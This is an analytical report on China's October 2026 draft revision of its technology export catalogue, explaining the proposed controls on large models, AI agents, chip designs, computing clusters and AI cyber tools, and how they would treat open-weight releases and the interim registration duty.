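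### Open releases before October 2026

No Chinese authority is publicly known to have licensed an open-weight release or punished a developer for making one between August 2020 and October 2026, although developers released several flagship models with open weights in that time. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written in mid-2026 while officials were discussing limits, found no published regulation on the subject, only reported meetings and a proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars.

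Unpublished licences are possible, but the pace of releases makes them unlikely. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model. Licensing can take about nine weeks. Moonshot could have applied months earlier, but it is hard to see what contract it would have submitted. A penalty would have been harder to keep secret than a licence, especially for a listed company such as MiniMax.

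The lack of known cases is better evidence about policy than about law. Officials may have thought that the catalogue did not cover these models. They may equally have thought that it did and chosen not to enforce it, or never considered the question. Webster writes that open releases benefited China by putting Chinese technology into workflows around the world and challenging American developers' prices. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also demanded security and control. Given so much official support for open releases, a provincial commerce office had little reason to test an ambiguous entry against DeepSeek. Its inaction would not prevent a later government from reading the entry more broadly.

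The lawyers' warnings from this period also leave out open release, although it was by far the most visible way Chinese weights were reaching foreigners. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues listed three arrangements that could easily breach the rules: moving a core team abroad, licensing or deploying a model abroad, and selling a company to a foreign buyer. Their guide was for companies planning deals and overseas operations, so the omission may partly reflect its readership. Still, the omission suggests that practitioners did not regard publishing weights as a pressing legal risk.

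### Whether the new entries fill a gap

The October 2026 draft would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, including large models. Legislators sometimes name a thing only to remove doubt, so the old entries may already have covered these technologies. MOFCOM called the revision routine work. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), says that the catalogue is mainly meant to draw boundaries, and observes that the ministry spent more time explaining what it would leave alone than what it would control. On that reading, the draft makes an existing power more precise.

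The same commentary calls the revision a small step towards making up for weaknesses in China's management of technology trade, which implies that something was missing. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the control points for some AI technologies had kept changing since the first draft to follow developments in the industry, which sounds more like writing new rules than restating old ones.

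The design of the draft is better evidence than either description. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters. This size limit would achieve little if an older entry already restricted general language models of every size. MOFCOM also said that most AI technology could "still" be exported freely after the change, which implies that it can be exported freely now.

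The interim arrangement also suggests that the ministry thought it was controlling exports that the 2020 entries did not cover. MOFCOM's announcement requires companies to register exports of the technologies in the draft from 16 October 2026 until the revised catalogue takes effect. If the old entries already covered large models, exporters would have needed a licence all along, and registration would add little. Some of the listed technologies may overlap with older entries, so registration could in principle apply on top of an existing licence requirement. For general models, though, registration makes more sense as a first control on exports that previously needed no licence.

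The draft builds on existing restrictions for some cyber technologies. Since 2020 the catalogue has restricted technology for discovering software vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code. The draft would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which looks like a clarification of the old entry. It would also prohibit AI-driven generation of malicious code, turning a licence requirement into a ban.

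The clarification reading is awkward when applied to general language models. If the 2020 entries had covered them, and if free uploads were exports, then DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot would have spent years openly exporting restricted technology without a licence. No official is known to have accused these companies of doing so.

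## What the October 2026 draft would control

In the summer of 2026, MOFCOM was asking leading developers how it might restrict general language models, which the 2020 entries fit poorly. According to Gradient Flow, these closed-door talks began in June, with MOFCOM leading and the NDRC also taking part. The draft catalogue that followed in October would restrict large models according to their training data, computing power, size and ranking. It would also add entries for AI agents, chip design, computing clusters and hacking tools.

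### The consultations of June and July 2026

Reuters reported the talks in early July. According to its later summary, carried by AsiaOne, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some the companies had not released. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* says the limits could apply to both closed and open-weight models, but that it was unclear whether or when they would be introduced.

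The Financial Times published its own account on 21 July, citing two people involved in the discussions. According to OODA Loop's summary, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, MOFCOM was asking the same three companies about limiting transfers of key training data abroad and stopping short of full access by limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service. The regulators were also consulting chipmakers and wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that the measures could go into the next revision of the export catalogue, and that people in the industry had warned regulators about tightening controls.

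The two news reports agree on the ministry and companies involved. They differ on what officials wanted to limit, since "overseas access" could include API access, which the Financial Times said would continue. The October draft is closer to the Financial Times version. MOFCOM confirmed part of the story on 16 October, when it told reporters that it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies before publishing the draft. It did not describe what officials had proposed to them.

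One idea under discussion sorted models into three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic models with the authorities, stronger models would need a security review, and the most capable future models would stay in China. Officials had not chosen an option when Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) appeared on 22 July.

The draft would ban the export of models trained on certain data and agents built for sensitive work. It would not ban the export of a general-purpose model for being too capable. The developer of the strongest such model in China would need an export licence, but could apply for one.

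### Announcement No. 48 and its annex

MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit 14 of these and restrict the other 26. The technical definitions are in the announcement's first annex.

Two accounts give most of the annex's AI provisions. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes some of the Chinese wording with the item codes, which end in J for prohibited technologies and X for restricted ones. Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, lists the numerical thresholds in more detail.

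| Group | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service | Models trained on important data and then offered as a service; the core technology of models that meet any one of three tests |
| Agents | High-performance agents built wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that reach set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use, or a combined standard for rapid decisions |
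| Chips | None | Advanced designs for processors, flash memory and working memory |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators |
| Cyber and information processing | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery; voiceprint recognition and other information processing |

These are still proposals, and officials can change any of the figures. The ministries invited comments on the technologies, thresholds and planned controls until 15 November 2026. Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on MOFCOM's website on 28 October, and no final version is known to have appeared by 5 December. However, exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

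### Models trained on core or important data

The terms "core data" and "important data" come from China's data laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data is a wider class. Under regulations in force since January 2025, it covers data from particular fields, groups or regions, or data of a certain precision or scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if altered, destroyed, leaked or misused. Ministries and local governments list the important data in their own areas.

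The draft would ban the export of models trained on core data and require a licence to export those trained on important data. A researcher quoted by Global Times summarised this as a ban on "core large models" and a restriction on "important large models". That summary is misleading because "core" and "important" describe the data, not the models. A small model could be banned from export because it was trained on a classified grid map, while a far more powerful one trained on public web pages could not be.

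Controlling a model because of its training data makes technical sense. Language models can memorise passages from that data and reproduce them, so a weights file sent abroad may contain some of the data. A buyer could then try to extract data that Chinese law would have stopped the developer from sending directly.

The entry is hard to apply, though. It sets no minimum amount of core data, so a few records among trillions of words might be enough to trigger it. Officials can't identify all of a model's training data from the weights alone, so they would depend on the company's own records. The entry also mentions only models offered as a service after training. Read literally, it would miss a model that a ministry built for its own staff, although exporting that model could reveal just as much. Other data and secrecy laws would probably cover such a case.

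This entry may matter less to most commercial developers than the three tests for large models, since these developers train largely on text from the public internet. It matters more to a company that adapts a model for a power grid, hospital network or government office. It would have to keep the sensitive version separate from the version it sells abroad. A prohibited model might also be unavailable to foreigners through an API, because MOFCOM's exemption for API access mentions only restricted models.

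### Agents and cyber tools

Rong describes two ways in which an AI agent could become restricted. The first requires an agent to meet any one of these standards:

- **Planning:** it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and a 90% success rate on the steps.
- **Teamwork:** at least 60 agents can work at the same time, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and agreeing at least 85% of the time.
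- **Tool use:** it can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeed equally often when a task needs three or more tools together.

Rong thinks the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could fall within these limits if the companies transferred them abroad or installed them on customers' machines there. An accuracy rate means little without a specified set of tasks. The same agent could plan 95% of office errands correctly and 60% of software projects. Until officials specify a test, a company could choose one that keeps its product outside the controls.

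The second route covers agents that make rapid decisions, and an agent must meet all of its conditions. It must either plan at least 20 steps ahead or coordinate at least 10 agents, and it must also direct at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat 90% of humans on a standard strategic contest. This describes software that could command a group of drones, as well as some game-playing systems. Rong points out that AI built by Tencent, NetEase and others already outplays more than 99% of professional players at games such as *StarCraft II*. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but they might need a licence to transfer the decision engine.

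The draft would prohibit the export of an agent that reaches the restricted level if its developer built it wholly or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. An identical agent sold to offices would need only an export licence. The distinction is easy to draw for a system made to order for the army, but harder for a general agent bought by an electricity company.

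The cyber entries are broader. The ban on AI-driven malicious code covers technology for altering the code as well as generating it, for instance so that security software no longer recognises it. Officials probably chose a licence rather than a ban for vulnerability discovery because defenders, such as banks checking their own software, look for flaws in much the same way as attackers do.

The draft is less clear about how the ban would apply to a general model that can write malicious code but wasn't designed to. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing, and that Chinese companies are trying to develop their own versions. If officials applied the ban to anything with the ability, it could cover the best coding models and override the draft's milder treatment of large models. The ban is more naturally read as covering tools built for that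 purpose, along with the methods and data used to build them, but developers of strong coding models would still want this confirmed in writing.

### Chip design and large clusters

The chip items cover designs for AI processors, flash memory and working memory, and none of them is prohibited. The conditions Rong lists include a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or below, floating-point capability, and advanced packaging and bonding methods. Global Times mentions designs for 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips, which place several pieces of silicon side by side or on top of each other in one package.

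Rong considers the threshold low. The 14-nanometre process is several generations old, so the entry would cover the designs of most leading Chinese chip companies, including Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT. They could still sell finished chips abroad, because MOFCOM says products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. Transferring drawings, intellectual property or custom manufacturing plans would need a licence. Rong sees the licence requirement as a way to stop foreign companies from acquiring designs through joint ventures.

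The cluster entry covers methods for making more than 10,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) work as one machine. These include connecting chips at high speed, scheduling the traffic between them, continuing training when some fail, and combining different kinds of chip. Failures are frequent at this scale, and a laboratory that handles them badly wastes much of its hardware. This know-how is particularly valuable in China, where American export controls make the best chips hard to obtain and developers have to get more out of weaker ones.

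According to Rong, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete computing centre of this size to a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia, or to hand over the source code of the system that manages it. The entry would not cover a smaller centre. A seller might split one large project into several contracts for 8,000 accelerators each, and officials would then have to decide whether the parts formed a single cluster.

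### The three tests for a large model

The most important entry for frontier developers restricts the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three conditions. That term must cover model weights as well as training know-how, because MOFCOM says that deploying a restricted model locally overseas counts as exporting technology. A developer can deploy a model this way by sending only the weights and the software to run them.

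A model meets the first test if its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) to train it. It meets the second if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The third test concerns capability. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) describes it loosely as covering models with certain world-leading capabilities. According to Token Runner, a note in the annex requires a model to rank in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model could therefore be the best in China without meeting this test.

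A developer can estimate its training compute with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one, a model performs roughly two operations for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which have many parts but use only a few of them for each token. Such a model can have a huge number of parameters and still take fairly little compute to train. Three invented models show how much the tests' results can differ.

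| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Test it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Ranking only, if it is in the top ten |
| B | 2.5 trillion | 60 billion | 40 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Size |
| C | 400 billion | 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Compute |

Model A used 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴, operations. This is roughly a seventeenth of the compute threshold, and the model has only half the parameters needed for the size test, so its export is unrestricted unless it ranks in the top ten. Model B used about two and a half times as much compute, which is still far below the threshold, but its size alone makes it restricted, even if it performs worse than Model A.

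Model C uses all its parameters for every token. It has far fewer parameters than either of the other models, but training it took about 17 times as much compute as training Model A. It only just meets the compute test. With 41 trillion training tokens instead of 42 trillion, its total would be 9.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

### Which Chinese models the tests would catch

Chan names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as existing models that meet the size test, and Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small, but Rong places it in the global top ten, so the ranking test could have restricted it. Of these four models, the new entry would most clearly apply to ERNIE 5.0, because the draft excludes technology that is already public and the developers of the other three have published the weights.

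Few Chinese models, if any, probably meet the compute test. By DeepSeek's figures, its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, activated 37 billion of them at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. If V4-Pro activates the same share of its parameters as V3 did, or about 88 billion, DeepSeek would have needed to train it on nearly 190 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, almost 13 times as many as it used for V3.

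A shortage of computing power makes such a jump less likely. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American rules on access to overseas data centres were delaying flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. American laboratories had also made it harder to train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Developers that cannot obtain enough chips have a strong reason to build sparse models like A and B, which the compute test misses.

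The short-lived American control on closed model weights may have influenced the choice of 10²⁶. It used the same figure, and Chinese officials could read it in translation. A threshold designed around the largest American training runs would catch few models from laboratories with less hardware, but it could catch more as Chinese chip production grows.

### Weaknesses of the three tests

Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so they know early whether they will need a licence. Officials would find the figure hard to check without the company's records, because they cannot work out from the weights how many operations went into training. The rule of thumb also covers only the main training run. Developers now use a good deal of compute afterwards on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, and it is unclear whether the draft counts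 this. The test also does not account for distillation, which can give a small model some of the abilities of a large one with a fraction of the compute.

Size is the easiest of the three to verify, because anyone with the weights file can count the parameters. But size is a poor guide to ability, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks so highly with fewer than 2 trillion parameters. A fixed limit also encourages developers to stay just below it. A laboratory planning a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could avoid the test by building one with 1.9 trillion, and would probably lose little performance.

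The ranking test corrects for some of this, because it measures what a model can do regardless of how its developer built it. It is also the least predictable test, because new models appear almost every week and a model's rank can change between the day a company signs a contract and the day it sends the weights. Ordinary licensing can take up to 45 working days, so a company whose model ranks ninth might find it quicker to wait for two stronger competitors to appear than to apply for a licence.

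The phrase "at the time of export" leaves the date uncertain, because an export could take place when the parties sign, when the developer sends the file or when the foreign customer first runs the model. If a company sends the first version when it ranks fifteenth and an improved version when it ranks eighth, the second transfer may need a licence even though the first did not.

Evaluations also rank models differently. Some use human users' preferences between answers and others use scores on examinations or programming tasks, so a model may come sixth on one list and eighteenth on another. According to Token Runner, the annex's definition does not specify whether a model must be in the top ten on every list, most lists or just one. Some lists count several versions of the same model separately, so one American company can fill three or four places and push a Chinese model out of the top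 ten. It may also be unclear which ranking applies to a first-rate model for mathematics or video.

The biggest gap is unreleased models. An unreleased model has no public rank, so it could be sold abroad without meeting the third test, however capable it is. The July reports said that officials were worried about such models. The other two tests would cover some of them, but an unreleased model built like Model A would meet none of the three. Officials could close this gap by requiring developers to submit unranked models for evaluation before export.

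The ranking test's standard also rises as American models improve. A Chinese model that drops out of the top ten as a result becomes freely exportable, even though it hasn't changed. A test meant to identify dangerous models would set a fixed level of ability, in cyberattacks for example, regardless of what competitors had achieved. The draft's test instead identifies models that give China a competitive advantage. These may often be the dangerous ones too, but the two groups will overlap less as the technology advances.

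### The ministry's reasons and the replies to them

MOFCOM's spokesperson described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The ministry wants to prevent AI technology from spreading improperly or escaping control. Its main example is malicious code, which non-state groups could use against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Chan quotes the ministry as wanting to ensure "that AI remains under human control". The spokesperson also said that all major economies control technology exports to some degree and that most of the new entries have specific technical limits.

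The comparison with other countries is partly fair. The American control on model weights lasted only a few months. But Chan reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, then lifted the restriction. That was harsher than anything in the Chinese draft, which would let foreigners use restricted models through an API. The Chinese draft is broader, though, because it would set a standing rule for every model that meets a test.

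Outside analysts emphasize rivalry more than the ministry does. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the draft could be a response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over AI and other key technologies. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, saw it as part of a wider fragmentation in trade, investment and access to technology. Some Chinese supporters of the draft also emphasize rivalry. Rong calls the listed technologies core national assets and describes the control list as a bargaining chip in international negotiations on AI. Cui Fan, the trade law professor who commented on TikTok and Manus, told Global Times that the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests and helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technologies.

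The contents of the draft support both explanations. Its treatment of malicious code fits the ministry's concern about misuse. Leaving API access unrestricted fits too, because the developer keeps control of the model. The rules on chip designs and large clusters have much less to do with misuse. They protect expertise that Chinese companies took years to develop under American sanctions, and they appear in the same announcement as controls on making solar cells.

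MOFCOM says the revision targets nobody, and the draft names no country. But the ministry does intend to favour some partners. It promised additional support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and said it wanted to help countries of the Global South build their own AI capacity. Licensing lets officials do this, since they can approve exports to some countries faster than to others.

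The ministry has also promised to update the catalogue and remove technologies that are outdated or no longer advanced. This is reassuring for an industry worried about excessive controls, and it would stop the fixed limits on size and compute from gradually covering ordinary products. It is harder to reconcile with the safety argument, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may be well behind the leaders. Officials could reply that defences will have improved by then, and that a control achieves little once similar models are available elsewhere. Those would be reasonable grounds for removing an old model, but they depend on what attackers and defenders can do at the time, and the ministry's stated criterion is only whether the technology is still advanced.

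## Open releases, overseas deployment and the registration duty

The October draft would require a Chinese developer to get an export licence before installing a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers or publishing the model's weights, though MOFCOM promises to grant licences for publication almost as soon as the developer files. Selling foreigners access to the model over the internet would not require a licence. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters only have to register, and DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly did so within a week.

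### Moving technology abroad and serving users abroad

MOFCOM's spokesperson said on 16 October 2026 that whether an overseas business involves a technology export depends on whether it moves restricted technology out of China. A foreign customer who queries a hosted model gets answers, while the weights stay with the developer. Yuyuan Tantian describes this as the difference between exporting a product and exporting a technology, and says people outside the industry easily confuse the two.

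A Chinese developer that hosts a model and keeps the weights can cut off a customer, but foreign competitors can still copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation).

The table shows how the ministry would treat each route for a restricted model once the revised catalogue is in force. SaaS (software as a service) is software that the provider runs and customers use online.

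| Route | Technology export? | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| API, app, website or SaaS | No | No export licence |
| Lightweight use on customers' own devices | No | No export licence |
| The company's own cloud abroad | Yes | A licence, which can be automatic |
| A foreign customer's servers | Yes | An ordinary licence |
| New open-weight release | Yes | An automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls | Nothing |
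| Technology in a published paper | Outside the controls | Nothing |
| Joint research using overseas resources | Yes | An automatic licence |

Some businesses sell API access abroad and also deploy their models there. For example, a company might copy its model to a data centre in Frankfurt to give European customers a faster service. It would need no licence to sell the API access, but copying the weights would be an overseas deployment. If the company owns the data centre, it could get an automatic licence. The position of a start-up that rents its servers is less clear. The spokesperson mentioned a company's own cloud only as an example of a deployment with relatively controllable risk, so rented servers might also qualify if only the developer can access the weights.

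Lightweight on-device use is the only exempt service that gives the customer a working copy of the weights. The ministry probably has in mind models that developers compress, with some loss of ability, to run on phones, cars and laptops. But it set no size limit, and a powerful workstation can run a much larger model than a phone can.

The draft would be hardest on sales to customers who want to run a model on their own servers, as banks, hospitals and governments often do to keep their data in-house. Liu Hongmei, one of the two Dacheng lawyers who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for licences and that the rules won't disrupt their overseas plans. She may be too optimistic, because ordinary licensing is slow and a customer in a hurry could choose an American model or download a Chinese one that is already public.

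The rules also leave gaps for research. The exclusion for papers covers technology that a paper has already made public, and the spokesperson's list of activities eligible for automatic licences does not include publishing a new paper. A scientist describing a restricted training method for the first time therefore fits neither category. Officials may regard such a paper as a form of open-sourcing, or as no export at all because nobody is buying anything. The list does include joint research using overseas resources, work on international standards, chip manufacturing at foreign plants, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. A Chinese team could presumably train a model with a foreign university on the university's machines, but it's less clear whether the university could then keep the weights and use them in a product.

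### Why a new open release would need a licence

Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. Weights that a developer has yet to release are not public, so the first upload moves them abroad. Token Runner also interprets the rules as covering new open releases. The automatic licence would give MOFCOM a record of each release before it happens and, if officials can refuse the licence, a last chance to stop it.

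Under this arrangement, a developer would need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model to one foreign bank, but only an automatic licence to release it to everyone. After publishing the weights, it could install them at the bank without a licence. This is backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse, since a criminal can download a public model but can't easily get one from a bank. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy. The spokesperson said the ministry wanted to support an open-source ecosystem for AI, and a private sale can give one foreign company something that China's own companies don't have.

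An automatic licence would not help a developer publish a model trained on core data, because no licence is available for a prohibited export.

The ministry has said little about how automatic licences would work. It describes their speed as *即报即出*, which roughly means that a company can export as soon as it files. The spokesperson said the system would "basically" achieve this, but gave no deadline and didn't say whether MOFCOM or the provincial commerce departments would issue the licences, or whether anyone could refuse one. If officials must grant the licence to every developer that files correctly, it is in effect a notification, but if they may refuse, it is a security review that usually goes quickly, and a developer could not safely announce a release date before hearing back.

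On a cautious reading, each substantial update to a public model is a new export. If Moonshot trained the public Kimi K3 further and published the result, it would release weights that nobody outside the company had seen, even though the design and old weights were already public. A compressed copy of the old weights reveals almost nothing new and probably counts as already public.

The same question arises when people fine-tune a public model, training it a little more for a particular task. If a French company does this in France, no technology leaves China. But a Shanghai company might fine-tune Kimi K3, which is public, for a foreign insurer and deliver weights that are not public. The new model would still exceed the draft's size limit, although the company added only a small part of what it can do. MOFCOM has not said whether officials would exclude the model because of its public origin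 or treat all of it as restricted. If the company fine-tuned it on important data, the model would arguably be restricted for that reason alone.

### What exporters have to register now

Since 16 October 2026, exporters have had to register on MOFCOM's online platform before exporting any of the 40 technologies in the draft. Announcement No. 48 lists four situations in which the duty applies:

- an exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property;
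- someone abroad receives permission to use technology held in China;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign person or company;
- MOFCOM specifically requires registration, by a notice or in another form.

The third situation extends beyond the transfers that the catalogue usually covers, and could include a foreign purchase of a Chinese start-up even if all its files and engineers stayed in Beijing. The fourth situation lets the ministry add cases without revising the announcement.

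None of the four mentions open-weight releases. The second fits them best, because the terms attached to a published model give people abroad permission to use it. The wording fits a company's own cloud less well. A foreign subsidiary that runs the model under a licence from its parent has received permission to use it, but a Chinese company that runs the foreign servers itself gives no one else that permission.

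The exporter enters basic details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. It can combine several technologies in one entry if it sends them to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise it should normally register them separately. The form suits a contract with one customer. Anyone with an internet connection can receive a free upload, and its price may be zero, but officials still learn from the form which model is coming and who is publishing it.

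Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, though they may consult either ministry. Registering takes little effort, so a company that is unsure about, for instance, its model's ranking will probably register anyway. A registration is therefore weak evidence that a model meets one of the draft's tests.

The registration duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. For instance, a developer that had agreed to send a foreign customer regular model updates would have to register before sending the remaining ones.

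The new duty differs from the older rule for freely exportable technology, under which a company registers its contract after signing it. The new duty also applies to technologies that the draft would ban. Until the ban takes effect, a company could apparently register and export them, unless an existing catalogue entry or another law prevents it. Registration would at least give officials warning, and they could respond with a temporary ban.

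MOFCOM cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as its legal basis. Its temporary powers over unlisted technologies depend on the State Council's approval, but in the announcement the ministries say only that they acted "with approval". Registration is milder than a ban or a licence requirement, so MOFCOM can argue that the power to impose those includes the power to require registration.

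Announcement No. 48 sets no penalty for failing to register. Officials might try to use the Foreign Trade Law's modest fine, but that is for failing to register a contract rather than a planned export. Larger companies probably have more to fear from annoying a ministry that will soon decide on their licences. Banks may also ask for proof of registration before they process a foreign payment, although this wouldn't hinder a free release.

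### The first registrations

Late on Thursday 22 October, when the duty had existed for six days, including a weekend, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, translated the post as saying that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". A closer translation is that the companies went through the registration formalities and completed the open release and the licensing for use overseas, with no mention of rights.

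Much of the English coverage presented the registrations as official approval. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called them a new approval for global use, though it also pointed out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek. Token Runner correctly notes that registration is not a licence. The two cases are good evidence that officials can process a registration quickly, but they don't show that anyone examined the models.

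MiniMax confirmed its part the next evening in a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the company had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several models, some recently released and others still to come. A developer can evidently register a model before being ready to publish it. MiniMax also seems to have assumed that its earlier releases did not cover later ones.

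The company disclosed this voluntarily, according to Eastmoney's *MINIMAX-W：完成若干模型开源及海外授权使用所需的技术出口登记手续* (2026), and it had good reason to reassure investors. Its shares rose more than 16% on 23 October, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The filing came out only that evening, so any effect of the news on the price probably came from the previous night's post.

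The evidence on DeepSeek is thinner, partly because it has no stock exchange filing to check. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to Stan. Yuyuan Tantian is affiliated with the state broadcaster, so it is well placed to hear of a registration, but it also wanted to show that the new rules were not burdensome. It did not name the models. A headline on Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) shows that DeepSeek published DeepInfer, its internal software for running models, on 20 October. The registration may have been for that software, a model or both.

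The release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is sometimes mentioned alongside these cases, came before the duty. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) cites NIST, the US standards agency, as saying that Z.ai released the model on 14 August and its weights two weeks later. The draft would therefore not apply to it, because the technology is already public.

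That exclusion can leave out models as capable as GLM-5.3. NIST's AI centre found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, and about four months behind the American frontier. When Anthropic tested its ability to exploit software flaws, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests in isolated environments, so they measure ability rather than real attacks. Still, China would be restricting AI-assisted vulnerability discovery a few months after a Chinese company openly released a model that nearly matched the American one on these tests. Z.ai said the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than it expected during post-training, the stage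 after the main training run, so a developer may learn late that its model needs a licence.

The releases since October have not tested the new system much. The only Qwen4 model that Alibaba has published openly is far below the draft's size limit, and the reported causes of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 were American. The weights of MiniMax's M4 are waiting for safety evaluations. M4 may be among the future models the company registered in October, and if so, registration is not delaying their release. No Chinese authority is publicly known to have refused or delayed a registration.

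### Whether large open-weight models will continue

The fear that Beijing would end open releases predates the draft. When Reuters reported the closed-door talks in July, The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* warned that China might pull back models that had benefited developers everywhere. Gradient Flow did not expect open Chinese models to disappear, but advised against counting on every future release. After 16 October the worry spread to financial markets and foreign policy circles, according to Yuyuan Tantian, which wrote its post partly to address that worry.

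The draft supports the more optimistic view. Caixin emphasised on the day of publication that past open releases were outside the controls and that future ones could get automatic licences. If officials had wanted to stop open releases, they could have required ordinary licences for them, as they did for installation on a foreign customer's servers. Analysts quoted by Global Times also said the new catalogue would not impede technological exchange.

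Yuyuan Tantian also defends openness on safety grounds. It argues that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so publishing the weights lets researchers and governments around the world check a model they could never have built. This is true, and notable coming from a state-affiliated account. But the same access also helps people who want to use a model for attacks, which the account does not address.

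The same post supports sceptics, because it describes the purpose of the wider system as precise interception, in which officials would identify and cut off particular transfers that might endanger national security. Such a system can let almost everything through and still stop one exceptional model. The promise of automatic licences is also easy to change, because MOFCOM revises the catalogue regularly and has not yet put the promise into a final text. Until October, a developer could upload its best model without telling the ministry, but it now has to announce the release in advance if the model is on the list.

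Open releases could also become less ambitious even if none is refused. A developer can avoid the paperwork by keeping its open models under the size limit and selling its largest model through an API, which companies with cloud businesses already have a commercial reason to do. If developers stop releasing their largest models openly, business strategy may be as much a cause as export control, and the draft would have made that strategy slightly more attractive.

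The prediction that large open releases will end looks premature on the evidence so far. The rules favour open releases over private transfers, and the only two registrations on record reportedly took less than a week. But neither is known to have involved a model that worried officials, so they are weak evidence of how registration would go for one that did.

The final catalogue should settle part of the dispute. The ministry's promise would be much more credible if the catalogue set a binding deadline for automatic licences and a short list of grounds for refusal. After that, the best test will be the first open release of a model that clearly exceeds the size or compute limit, particularly if the developer discloses when it filed and when it received the licence. A refusal would be even stronger evidence, but a private company has little reason to publicise one, though a listed company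 such as MiniMax might have to tell its investors.

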